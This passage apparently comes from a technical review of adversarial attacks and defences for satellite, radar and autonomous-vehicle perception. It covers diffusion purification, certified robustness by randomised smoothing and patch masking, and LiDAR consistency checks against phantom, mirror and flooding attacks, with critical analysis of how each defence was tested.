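With a common noise schedule, the strongest setting of UAD-RS adds noise with a standard deviation of about 50 brightness steps, measured against the original scene. Averaging over $N$ pixels reduces that to $50/\sqrt{N}$. A car covers about 90 pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel, so the uncertainty in its average brightness is about 5 steps. At one metre per pixel, it covers about eight pixels and the uncertainty is about 18 steps, enough to hide a grey car on asphalt. The diffusion model might well reconstruct an empty road in its place, whereas an airport's long runways would still be recognisable. A defence that works for scene classification could therefore fail for vehicle detection.

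Studies of other kinds of images report similar problems. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that purifiers rarely recover the original image and more often smooth the perturbation away. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) argues that applying equally strong noise across the whole image damages normal pixels along with the altered ones. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) argues that existing methods disrupt an image's content too much.

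Radar images would probably be even harder to clean. Yu and colleagues tested only optical images, and they warn that very bright pixels can lead to uneven cleaning. Radar images of vehicles contain many such pixels. Speckle also grows stronger with brightness, unlike the added noise. A purifier that smoothed speckle could remove a weak scattering centre that distinguishes one tank from another, and it might keep an attacker's reflector, which looks like any other bright spot.

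Purification also takes time. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) describes a fast version that needs 0.1 seconds per photograph on a graphics processor. This delay matters little for archived images but more for images processed on a satellite. For radar, Arun, Soni and Raj (2026) review defences that combine several generative networks in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of SAR ATR via GANs and Deep Learning*. They report large gains in robustness, but also memory use and delays that make the defences difficult to run in real time on small devices.

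### Attackers who know about the defence

In their white-box tests, Yu and colleagues computed the perturbations on the unprotected classifier and purified the images afterwards. The attacker therefore knew about the classifier but not the purifier, and designed the perturbations to fool the classifier alone. Almost any processing can spoil a perturbation designed for a different system, so correct classification after purification is weak evidence of robustness.

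An adaptive attacker includes the purifier $P_n$, with its random noise $n$, in the calculation:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\;\mathbb{E}_n\big[L(\theta,\,P_n(x+\delta),\,y)\big].$$

The attacker can handle the randomness by averaging the gradient over several draws of the noise. JPEG compression is another obstacle because its rounding leaves no useful gradient. The attacker can run the real compression, then calculate the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. This works because a compressed image is close to the original.

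*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression and added noise as defences on 60 pages of a web shop that an AI agent had to read. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%.

The shortcut works less well on diffusion purifiers, which, according to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, noticeably change even clean images. This can make them look stronger than they are, because the attack fails when its gradient is poor. *ADBM* (2024) instead calculates the full gradient through every denoising step, and concludes that earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure, a well-known diffusion purifier, were insufficient. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise cites a finding that the benefits of diffusion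 models had been overestimated. In the fast purifier's tests on photographs, an attack built for diffusion purification left one network with 16.6% accuracy under DiffPure and 34.1% under the fast purifier.

Those percentages don't apply directly to satellite images. But UAD-RS adds and removes noise in much the same way as DiffPure, so its 66% could fall a long way under a similar test. The table compares how researchers tested the main defences.

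| Defence | Attacks in the test | Did the attacker know the defended system? | Scatterers or physical changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and compression, Wickramasinghe and colleagues | 20-step PGD | Yes | No |
| Training on scatterers, *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* | PGD and one to three scatterers | Yes | Simulated scatterers only |
| Hyperspectral training, Zhang and colleagues | FGSM, PGD, CW, AutoAttack | Yes | No |
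| Diffusion purification, Yu and colleagues | Five attacks on the classifier, two transfer attacks | No, only the classifier at most | No |

Adversarial training does better here partly because it adds no separate component that an attacker could overlook. PGD attacks the trained network directly.

#### An attack that claims to survive defences

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report in *SRAW-Attack* that their attack, which warps a radar image and moves the background more than the vehicle, remains effective against three defences. On MSTAR, it fooled an undefended ResNet 82% of the time. This fell to 63% after adversarial training, 79% with JPEG compression and 80% with randomised smoothing, which adds noise and takes a vote among the resulting labels.

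The result after adversarial training fits the earlier pattern, since the network was trained on small changes in brightness and then tested on a change in shape. But the network was also weak against ordinary PGD, which still fooled it 48% of the time, while the full ARMOR networks lost only about 12% to 22% of their correct answers to PGD. The researchers do not state whether SRAW accounted for each defence. They also acknowledge that producing the warp with a real radar is still difficult, and suggest false radio signals as a possible method.

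*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, lists an attack on ordinary photographs that its inventors report as surviving both DiffPure and JPEG compression.

### Reliance on the background

Zhang, Qin and colleagues warp the background because they believe that radar classifiers depend on it too much. Their evidence includes heat maps showing which parts of an image contributed most to the classifier's answer, and these often highlight the ground more than the vehicle. The SMGAA experiments seem to conflict with this, because scatterers that started in the background were much less effective. Both findings can be true, since one added bright spot leaves most of the background unchanged, while a warp distorts all of it.

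The most direct remedy would be to image each vehicle with radar in several places, so that a network could no longer identify it from the surrounding field. A cheaper option is to cut the vehicles out, using the public SARBake outlines, and paste them onto other backgrounds. However, the radar shadow and the echoes between vehicle and ground belong to the original scene, and a network might learn to recognise the cut edges. None of the defences in the table was tested with either remedy.

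A better dataset might make a classifier look less robust by removing what Zhang, Qin and colleagues call "negative robustness", the apparent protection a network gets from relying on the field. Researchers could check whether a network relies on the field by erasing the vehicles and their shadows from the test images. With ten classes, a network that still scored well above the 10% expected from guessing would be recognising the field.

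## What can be proved about robustness

A certificate covers every attack within a stated set of changes, not just the attacks somebody tried when testing the defence. How useful it is depends on whether that set includes the changes a real attacker would make.

### Randomised smoothing

Exact proofs about large networks require too much computation. Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network. It runs the network on many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every pixel, and returns the most common label.

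If that label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the image can't overturn it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how small the change has to be. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other label. The winning label then stays the same for every perturbation $\delta$ with

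$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The size $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations; for example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33. A defender who knows only $p_A$ can set $p_B = 1 - p_A$, which gives $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The proof starts from the fact that a perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Among all networks with the same $p_A$, the one that suffers most from this shift has a flat boundary between two classes, at right angles to $\delta$. For that network, the probability of the winning label falls to

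$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Every other network does at least as well.

The proof holds for any network, however it was designed or trained, but it assumes Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every pixel and that the attacker can't predict. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network alone, and it ensures only that the label can't change, so the label may still be wrong.

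Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, accepting a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per image on a graphics card of the time. Labelling an image without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the vote was too close to settle the label for 12% of images. An attacker could also cause such close votes with a change inside the certified radius.

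The noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, a network trained on noisy images with $\sigma = 0.25$ labelled 67% of test images correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The best noise level for a radius of 3 gave 44% accuracy, and only 12% of images were both labelled correctly and certified at that radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several later papers that found an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models.

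### A radar example

As an illustration, suppose a smoothed classifier receives a radar image of 128 by 128 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the winning label has a probability of at least 0.99. The certified radius is

$$R = 0.25 \times 2.33 \approx 0.58.$$

If the change is spread evenly over the 16,384 pixels, this radius allows each pixel to change by $0.58/\sqrt{16{,}384} \approx 0.0045$, or about 1.2 grey levels out of 255. The table compares some possible changes with the radius.

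| Change to the image | Size | Covered by the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 1 grey level | 0.50 | Yes |
| Every pixel by 8 grey levels, the limit in the ARMOR experiments | 4.02 | No |
| Nine pixels by 0.19 | 0.57 | Yes |
| Nine pixels by 0.5, as one reflector might cause | 1.50 | No |

The reflector's size is $\sqrt{9 \times 0.5^2} = 1.5$. To cover it at the same probability, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of about 0.64, or 164 grey levels, which would obscure most of the vehicle. With the original noise, $p_A$ would have to exceed 0.999999999. To establish that with the same 0.1% risk of error, the defender would need about 7 billion noisy copies, all with the same label.

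The example also understates the defender's difficulty, because a real reflector can change more than nine pixels and may dim the rest of the image.

A reflector that changes the image by more than $R$ may still fail to fool the classifier. But Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger guarantee follows from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone, because for any perturbation larger than $R$, some network with the same probabilities would change its label. Versions with unequal noise certify larger changes in some directions than in others. A defender could add more noise where a reflector might appear, but the simulated attacks put reflectors on the vehicle itself, where the classifier most needs a clear image.

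### Smoothing with generated views

Gaussian noise does not resemble anything a radar would record. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noise with artificial views of the same vehicle. The method turns the suspect image into an internal three-dimensional representation and renders it from a compass direction and elevation picked at random from those in the training data. A diffusion model then produces a radar image from the result. The classifier labels several such views, and the method outputs the most common label.

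The table gives accuracy on MSTAR. The limits for FGSM and PGD are about 1.3 grey levels per pixel if values run from 0 to 1, much tighter than those in most of the experiments described earlier.

| Attack | No defence | Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.002$ | One generated view | Ten generated views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 99.5% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| FGSM, limit 0.005 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 83.5% | 94.4% |
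| PGD, limit 0.005 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.4% | 94.2% |
| OTSA, three scatterers | 30.5% | 27.6% | 75.3% | 85.6% |
| SMGAA, one scatterer | 53.9% | 60.3% | 81.5% | 91.6% |

A single generated view recovers most of the accuracy and the vote adds about ten points, so the method works largely like purification. Its resistance to added scatterers is more interesting than its resistance to faint noise, because training on PGD noise gave almost no protection against scatterers.

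The comparison with Gaussian noise is much weaker. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.01, or 2.6 grey levels, cut accuracy on clean images to 28.9%. A network trained on noisy images should cope with far more noise than that, but the paper does not mention such training. It is also hard to see how noise of half a grey level could raise clean accuracy from 90.0% to 99.5%. The columns may come from different networks or sets of images.

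Semantic smoothing has improved robustness in experiments but comes with no proof. A smoothing proof needs a limit on how much a perturbation can change the distribution of random copies. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states this requirement in general form, using a distance between two probability distributions. For Gaussian noise, the distance follows directly from $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$. In semantic smoothing, the generator takes the attacked image as input, and nobody has calculated how much a small change to that image could alter the generated views. In principle, a perturbation could make every view look like a different vehicle.

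Brignac and colleagues leave this question and adaptive attacks to future work. Their attacks targeted the classifier without the generator, so their results have the same weakness as the purification results in the previous section.

### Certificates for patches

A patch certificate assumes that an attacker can change only a limited area of the image, but can change that area in any way. PatchCleanser, a 2022 method by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, covers parts of the image with masks, placed so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is.

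Suppose the network labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. After an attacker adds a patch, the network still gives the correct label whenever one of the masks hides the patch. If the first mask leaves the patch visible and the label is wrong, at least one second mask will hide the patch and correct the label. The software can therefore identify the correct label as the one that stays the same under every second mask.

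*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet photographs against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network. The number of masked copies it may have to check grows with the square of the number of masks.

CertMask needs only one round of masking and hides each possible patch location six times. The published theorems do not establish its reported certified accuracy of 75.5%, because they cover only the placement of the masks, not the vote. When the masked copies of an image get different labels, the software returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the most common label if there is none. If the six copies that hide the patch get the correct label and the attacker leaves one other copy correct, the correct label has seven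 votes. The exactly-six rule then no longer selects it, and a wrong label could win with the remaining votes.

Patch certificates suit a single reflector better than Gaussian smoothing does, because nine very bright pixels in a small square count as one small patch. However, the proof assumes one patch of known maximum size. A single mask large enough to cover four reflectors around a vehicle would also hide the vehicle. A reflector that dims the rest of the image also breaks the assumption, because it changes pixels outside the patch. CertMask was tested only on everyday photographs.

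PatchCleanser's condition also refers to the clean image, which an operator doesn't have after an attack. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify images that already contain a patch.

### Certificates for several inputs at once

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies a network that receives a camera image and a LiDAR depth image. The method repeatedly picks a random subset of pixels from each image, runs the network on those pixels alone, and takes a vote. If the attacker has changed only a few pixels, most subsets contain none of them.

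Let $q$ be the probability that a random subset avoids every altered pixel. In the worst case, every other subset switches from the winning label to the runner-up. The result is therefore safe if

$$p_A - p_B \ge 2(1-q).$$

Even if the network gave the same label every time, $q$ would have to be at least one half.

The researchers tested this on KITTI Road, where the network marks which pixels show drivable road. They used 231 scenes for training and 58 for testing. Each image has 375 by 1,242 pixels, or 465,750 in total, and each subset kept 9,000 camera pixels and 1,000 depth pixels. If the attacker changes $r$ pixels in each image,

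$$q \approx \Big(1 - \frac{9{,}000}{465{,}750}\Big)^{r}\Big(1 - \frac{1{,}000}{465{,}750}\Big)^{r},$$

which falls below one half when $r$ exceeds 31. The guarantee therefore covers at most 31 altered pixels in each image, and fewer in practice because the test used only 100 subsets per scene. MMCert still gave better guarantees than an older method that draws from both images as one pool.

The threat model lets the attacker change both sensors' data at once, altering pixels anywhere to any value. In this respect it fits an attacker who uses one object to mislead both sensors. But the bound is on the number of altered pixels, and an object covers too many. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a box half a metre wide and high at 20 metres would cover 18 by 18 pixels, or 324. It would have to be about 65 metres away to cover only 31.

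The scores are also averages over all pixels, so a certified accuracy of 99% would leave more than 4,600 pixels without a guarantee, enough to cover the whole box. And finding the road is a different task from detecting obstacles in three dimensions.

#### One object seen by two sensors

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the problem of one object seen by both sensors. It certifies camera-LiDAR detectors when the car ahead turns or changes its distance, which alters both sensors' data together. The guarantee holds within a set range of angles or positions for the car, rather than for a set number of pixels.

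Their program checks closely spaced poses, such as every 0.1 degrees, with 1,000 noisy copies at each. To cover the poses in between, it measures how much the data could differ from the nearest checked pose. If the camera data differ by at most $M_x$ and the LiDAR data by at most $M_p$, with noise levels $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_p$, the combined shift is

$$\sqrt{\frac{M_x^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{M_p^2}{\sigma_p^2}}.$$

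The detector reports the median confidence over the noisy copies. The shift determines which lower percentile the proof can guarantee. If each sensor's data differ by half its noise level, the shift is 0.71 and the guarantee falls from the median to the 24th percentile.

Huang and colleagues used a driving simulator to test 62 scenes for each kind of movement, with camera images of only 64 by 87 pixels. The table gives the share of scenes with a guaranteed detection (confidence above 0.8) and the share with a guaranteed accurate box (one whose overlap with the true box is more than half their combined volume).

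| Detector | Sensors | Turned by up to 30°: detection / accurate box | Placed 10 to 15 m away: detection / accurate box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% / 0% | 27% / 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% / 53% | 61% / 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The researchers conclude that fusion models are more robust than those with one sensor. CLOCs was the only detector with guaranteed accurate boxes over these ranges, but the camera-only detector had more guaranteed detections than CLOCs when the car turned. FocalsConv had no guarantees when the distance varied. The proof assumes that between two neighbouring poses the data never differ by more than they do at those two poses. The researchers checked this assumption only by experiment.

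These certificates cover an ordinary car in different poses. An object like the one in MSF-ADV has a new shape, with many vertices that can move separately. The method could in principle cover changes in shape, but a grid with ten values for each of 30 shape parameters would have $10^{30}$ points.

A limited search of research preprints found no robustness certificate for fused 3D detection published in 2025 or 2026. Recent work on robust fusion instead reports measured gains under sensor faults. *SARFusion* (2026), where "SAR" does not refer to radar, chooses between camera, LiDAR and fused data for each object. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) adds a small correction module to an existing detector and reports gains in mean average precision of 4.4% in low light and 1.2% when camera images are missing.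 Neither fault involves an attacker choosing the worst possible input.

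## Consistency checks on vehicle sensors tested by experiment

A consistency check tests whether sensor data follow regularities that real objects obey. Unlike a certificate, it does not need a limit on what the attacker can change. A real car, for example, blocks the view of whatever is behind it, moves continuously and shows up in more than one sensor. False data often break one of these regularities, and software can check for this without knowing how the attacker produced the data.

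### Occlusion and free space

A real car a few metres ahead returns about 2,000 LiDAR points, yet 60 false points were enough to make a detector report a car there. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* traced this weakness to distant or half-hidden cars, which also return few points. Detectors learn from these to accept sparse clusters, but don't learn that a nearby, unobstructed car can't return so few points.

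Training on such false cars barely helped. The attack's success rate fell from 84% to 70% on one detector and from 88% to 80% on another, and accuracy on the real cars that were hardest to see fell by more than 10%. The researchers therefore wrote the rule into a separate program, CARLO, which checks every vehicle the detector reports. For each one, it counts the LiDAR points in front of the reported box, inside it and behind it, all within the same line of sight, and calculates

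$$g = \frac{n_{\text{behind}}}{n_{\text{front}} + n_{\text{inside}} + n_{\text{behind}}}.$$

Suppose 2,000 beams point towards a phantom. If 60 of them return false points and the other 1,940 hit the road and buildings beyond, $g$ is 97%. With a real car, only a few beams get past, mostly through the windows. This count takes about 5 milliseconds per vehicle but leaves some cases unclear. For those, CARLO divides the box into 25-centimetre cells and measures how much is empty space, which takes about 100 milliseconds. Because few vehicles need the slower check, the average is 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle.

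On KITTI recordings with simulated false points, CARLO cut the attack's average success rate from around 80% to 5.5%. It detected about 95% of the fake vehicles, and at least 99.5% of the vehicles it rejected were fake. All the real vehicles it rejected were at least 40 metres away.

The same paper also proposes SVF, a detector with the check built in. A first network looks at the points from the sensor's own viewpoint, where gaps and overlaps are easy to see, and estimates the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle. A second network then uses those probabilities to detect objects in three dimensions. SVF lowered the average attack success rate to 2.3%, but it requires retraining the detector and slightly reduces accuracy. Two older designs that also combined both views were as vulnerable as ordinary detectors because they relied mainly on the three-dimensional view.

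#### How attackers got past these checks

Hallyburton and colleagues found that CARLO works only at short range. The number of points on a car falls with the square of its distance, so a car with 2,000 points at 6 metres has only about 80 at 30 metres, where 60 false points look normal. In their tests at 30 metres, the attack succeeded almost as often with CARLO as without it. An attacker could create a phantom at that distance and move it closer, so that the self-driving car's software would already be tracking it before CARLO could flag it.

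CARLO's check also gives attackers a way to make it reject real cars, by adding false points behind a car so that beams appear to have passed through it. In experiments, this worked more than 40% of the time on cars 50 metres away, using up to 200 randomly scattered points.

The frustum attack, which places false points in line with a real vehicle, defeated the defences CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher in experiments. The geometry suggests two reasons. A phantom directly behind a real car lies in space hidden from the LiDAR, so a free-space check doesn't flag it. From the sensor's position, its points also overlap the real car, where SVF treats vehicle points as plausible.

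### Shadows and continuity over time

Shadow-Catcher, from 2021, examines the region behind each detected object. A solid object should leave a gap in the LiDAR data there. If the sensor is at height $H$ and the object's rear edge is at distance $d$ and height $h$, the gap on flat ground has length

$$\frac{d\,h}{H-h}.$$

A car 1.5 metres tall, standing 10 metres from a LiDAR mounted 1.8 metres above the road, blocks the beams from reaching the 50 metres of road behind it. A phantom object made of a few dozen points leaves no such gap, because most beams still reach the road behind it.

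Hallyburton and colleagues reproduced Shadow-Catcher and got worse results than its inventors reported. They point out that the inventors tuned the method on their test data and gave it the true position of each object. A car has to rely on its own detector, and an error in the detector's bounding box also misplaces the expected shadow.

In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) ran the same check on 191 phantoms from recordings of a real roadside mirror. At one setting it flagged 68.1% of the phantoms, but also every genuine vehicle at similar distances, because the region behind those vehicles wasn't empty. No setting separated the two groups. The exact percentages aren't comparable because the genuine vehicles came from a simulator and the phantoms from a real sensor, but a check that flags every genuine vehicle is unusable however many phantoms it detects.

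ADoPT (2023) checks for continuity between scans. If a car travels at 50 km/h and scans ten times a second, a stationary object ahead should be about 1.4 metres closer in each scan. A cluster that appears 6 metres ahead is suspicious if it was not at 7.4 metres one scan earlier.

A mirror image passes this test because it shows a real object and moves as smoothly as the car and that object do. ADoPT's check flagged none of the 191 phantoms, even though Bouferroum and colleagues gave it ideal information about each object's motion. CARLO's check also flagged none when the box fitted the phantom tightly, and only two when the box was the size of a full car. Each false point comes from the sensor's own pulse, and the mirror blocks the beams that would otherwise show empty space.

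### LiDAR position and inertial motion

Many vehicles estimate their position by simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which matches each LiDAR scan to earlier ones and calculates how far the vehicle has moved. To avoid mismatches, SLAM software ignores pairs of points that are too far apart. *D-SLAMSpoof* describes an attack that exploits this limit by moving a false wall slowly enough that the software still pairs its points from scan to scan. The false wall then shifts the position estimate in a consistent direction.

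In simulated attacks on three SLAM programs along three recorded routes, the moving wall caused errors of at least 3 metres 87.2% of the time, compared with 22.8% for a stationary wall. The moving wall also worked in an indoor trial with a real laser and an older LiDAR.

The paper's defence, ISD-SLAM, compares the SLAM estimate with the vehicle's inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and can't be fooled by light. It calculates

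$$D = w_{\text{ori}}\,E_{\text{orientation}} + w_{\text{speed}}\,E_{\text{speed}},$$

where the two $E$ terms are the disagreements about direction and speed, and the weights $w$ set their importance. When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the software discards the SLAM estimate, continues on inertial data alone and restarts SLAM after the attack.

In simulation, ISD-SLAM detected 97% of the position errors, and 96% of its alarms were correct. The paper doesn't report the detection delay, and the indoor trial tested only the attack. The designers also found it hard to choose good weights for a route they didn't know in advance. An attacker who increased the error slowly enough might keep $D$ below the threshold, but the moving-wall attack was not designed to do this.

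Inertial data can substitute only for a short time, because their errors accumulate. A heading error of half a degree puts a car 44 centimetres to one side after 50 metres. The paper cites an analysis in which a sideways error of 29 centimetres could be enough to take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road.

### Agreement between cameras, LiDAR and radar

LIFE, a defence that Hallyburton and colleagues discuss, compares the objects that camera and LiDAR detect, then compares the raw data from both. It is therefore suited to catching a phantom object that appears in the LiDAR data where the camera shows an empty road. The frustum attack avoids this mismatch between the sensors. Hallyburton and colleagues argue that LIFE would miss the attack, but they did not test this.

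The argument is strongest for a single camera, which can't measure distance. LIFE's tests used stereo cameras, which can, although their precision falls quickly with range. For two cameras half a metre apart with a focal length of 720 pixels, a one-pixel matching error shifts the estimated distance by about 2.5 metres at 30 metres and 10 metres at 60. Such a pair could plausibly expose a phantom 7 metres behind a car at 30 metres but not at 60.

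Radar seems to offer a better check because it measures distance directly at both ranges. However, a limited search found no experiment that used radar to detect false LiDAR points, and the reliability score proposed for camera-radar fusion is still only a design.

### Removing phantoms made by mirrors

Since a mirror phantom passes the older checks, MirrorGuard checks for the mirror itself. It relies on three facts about reflection: the line of sight to every phantom point crosses the mirror's surface, an opaque mirror blocks the direct view of anything behind it, and light that bounces off the mirror twice comes back weaker. A mirror that reflects 70% of the light at each bounce returns at most $0.7^2 = 49\%$.

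MirrorGuard first finds large, flat, upright surfaces in the scan, then groups the points that seem to lie behind them. If a group persists for several scans and is mostly dark compared with other objects at the same distance, the program deletes its points before any detector receives them. Appearing behind a flat surface is not enough to identify a phantom. When the researchers deleted everything that appeared behind one, only 58% of the deleted points belonged to a phantom.

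The full method did much better on nine recordings of a vehicle driving past a real mirror at about 8 km/h. It removed 96.3% of the phantom vehicle's points, and 98.3% of the points it removed were phantom points. It wrongly removed 483 of the 22.9 million other points. The best of five machine-learning detectors trained on the same recordings matched these figures, but it found only half of the phantom points when the mirror's angle was outside the range in its training data.

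MirrorGuard takes 59 milliseconds on average to process a scan, without a graphics processor. Waiting for confirmation adds a larger delay. About 95% of points skip this wait, but points in the direction of a suspected mirror reached the driving software 0.73 seconds after the scan, instead of 0.13. At 20 km/h, the car travels 4.1 metres in 0.73 seconds. A pedestrian walking in front of the mirror would presumably appear late as well, since MirrorGuard delays everything in that direction.

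The researchers also connected MirrorGuard to the Autoware driving software in a simulator. The car stopped for the phantom in all 20 runs without MirrorGuard and in none with it. At higher speeds the phantom is in view for fewer scans. At 35 km/h, MirrorGuard missed the phantom in one of five runs at each of two mirror angles, when the phantom appeared in only three scans.

MirrorGuard covers flat, stationary mirrors that add a false object, but not mirrors that hide a real one. It could also in principle mistake a person behind a glass bus shelter for a phantom, because the person appears behind a flat surface, as a phantom does, and the glass dims the echo. In one city recording that included shop windows, the program didn't wrongly remove anything in the car's path, but the researchers have not tested glass façades systematically.

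### Recovering a flooded scan

Flooding scatters the points at random, so it leaves no believable object to check. But the real echo still reaches the sensor. For each direction, a LiDAR records the strength of the incoming light over time (the full waveform), then picks one peak and discards the rest. During flooding, the peak it picks usually comes from the attacker.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* uses a pattern visible only before this step. Many LiDARs fire several lasers at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so the same false pulses reach every receiver at the same moments. Real echoes arrive at different times because each laser hits something different. The paper's network, PULSAR-Net, marks and removes the shared pulses, and the sensor then picks the strongest remaining peak.

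PULSAR-Net needed the comparison between receivers to work. In simulated flooding attacks on nuScenes scenes, one detector's mean average precision fell from 70% to zero. PULSAR-Net restored it to 63% when five lasers fired together, but it stayed below 1% when they fired one at a time. Subtracting the average waveform instead left so many false points that mean average precision stayed below 5%.

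The researchers then flooded a nearly production-ready LiDAR that could output its waveforms. They had trained the network only on simulated attacks, yet it recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary scenes and 73% in driving scenes at up to 30.5 km/h. The network processes about 32 scans a second on a powerful graphics card. The researchers did not analyse how often it creates nonexistent objects in driving scenes. Most carmakers couldn't adopt it yet, because commercial sensors rarely output waveforms.

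### Informed attackers and moving vehicles

| Defence | Attack in the main tests | Attacker who knew the defence | Tests in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | Simulated points in real recordings | One strategy, which failed | Recorded drives only |
| SVF | Simulated points in real recordings | Reported as unsuccessful | Recorded drives only |
| ISD-SLAM | Simulated moving wall | Not tested | Simulation only |
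| MirrorGuard | Real mirror | Several strategies, in simulation or edited recordings | Real drives at about 8 km/h, processed afterwards |
| PULSAR-Net | Real flooding | Not tested | Real driving scenes at up to 30.5 km/h |

CARLO shows why the third column should be read with caution. Its designers assumed that an informed attacker would try to shrink the phantom's box so that it contained less free space. They tested this by moving and stretching the false points as a group, which hardly changed the size of the box, and concluded that CARLO was highly resistant. However, a simpler attack that placed the phantom farther away succeeded against it.

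The tests of MirrorGuard are broader. When phantoms were twice as bright as recorded, it removed fewer of their points, 89% on the real recordings and 82% in simulation, but the simulated car still didn't stop. The researchers also placed phantoms next to real objects to make MirrorGuard remove real points, and it deleted at most 7.2% of a pedestrian's points. However, they mostly varied one property at a time, and an attacker could search for a combination that works better.

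No defence in the table has controlled the brakes of a real car during an attack.

### The cost of false alarms

A car runs these checks constantly, and almost always when nobody is attacking it. If it makes $r$ checks a second on each of $n$ objects, and each check has a probability $p$ of a false alarm, the average time between false alarms is

$$T = \frac{1}{r\,n\,p}.$$

With ten checks a second on one object and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, that is

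$$\frac{1}{10 \times 1 \times 0.001} = 100 \text{ seconds},$$

or 36 false alarms an hour. With ten vehicles in view, it is one every 10 seconds. A driver who spent 500 hours a year on the road and met one real attack in that time would have 18,000 false alarms for each real one, even with a single object to check.

CARLO's precision of 99.5% is misleadingly high because every test scene contained an attack. At that precision, catching 950 phantoms in 1,000 scenes means wrongly rejecting about five real vehicles. If those errors persisted in normal driving, where there are no phantoms to catch, a system making ten scans a second would raise a false alarm about every 20 seconds. The true rate may be lower, since 99.5% was the minimum precision, and Bouferroum and colleagues found no false alarms among 5,500 simulated vehicles.

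A reasonable target for a check that can trigger hard braking would be less than one false alarm per 1,000 hours. At ten checks a second, that is less than one in 36 million checks. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 3,000 hours of driving without a false alarm. MirrorGuard's real city recordings contain 459 scans, which is less than a minute at ten scans a second. MirrorGuard removed nothing in the car's path in those scans, but that result is compatible with a false alarm every 15 seconds.

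Requiring several alarms in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent, because whatever causes an error in one scan is usually still there in the next. Five independent errors at 0.1% each would almost never occur in a row. Waiting for five scans also takes half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres.

### What the car should do after an alarm

The mildest response to an alarm is to give the suspect sensor less weight. A false alarm then does little harm, provided that the other sensors can see the object. CARLO responds more drastically by deleting the object, so a false alarm can make the driving software miss a real car. It would be safer to keep the object, mark it as uncertain and check for it with another sensor.

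Slowing down gently allows more time for that. A car that brakes at 1 metre per second squared for two seconds goes from 50 to about 43 km/h, which shortens its braking distance by 27%. Most passengers would tolerate this occasionally, but not every 100 seconds.

Stopping unexpectedly can itself cause a crash. In the simulated mirror attack, the car stood still for a median of 0.88 seconds, but when the researchers added a car behind it, the second car hit it in all five runs. The following driver took 1.75 seconds to react, which is realistic for an unexpected stop. A defence that made an emergency stop for every suspected phantom would therefore create the same danger as the attack.

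Flooding justifies a stronger response because the car may no longer detect a pedestrian. The PULSAR-Net paper recommends slowing down or driving to a safe place, using the reconstructed points as a guide. It proposes activating the network only after a separate detector has recognised the attack, and cites one that succeeds at least 90% of the time at cruising speed. None of the experiments compared these responses or measured how often an attacker could stop traffic by deliberately triggering the alarm.
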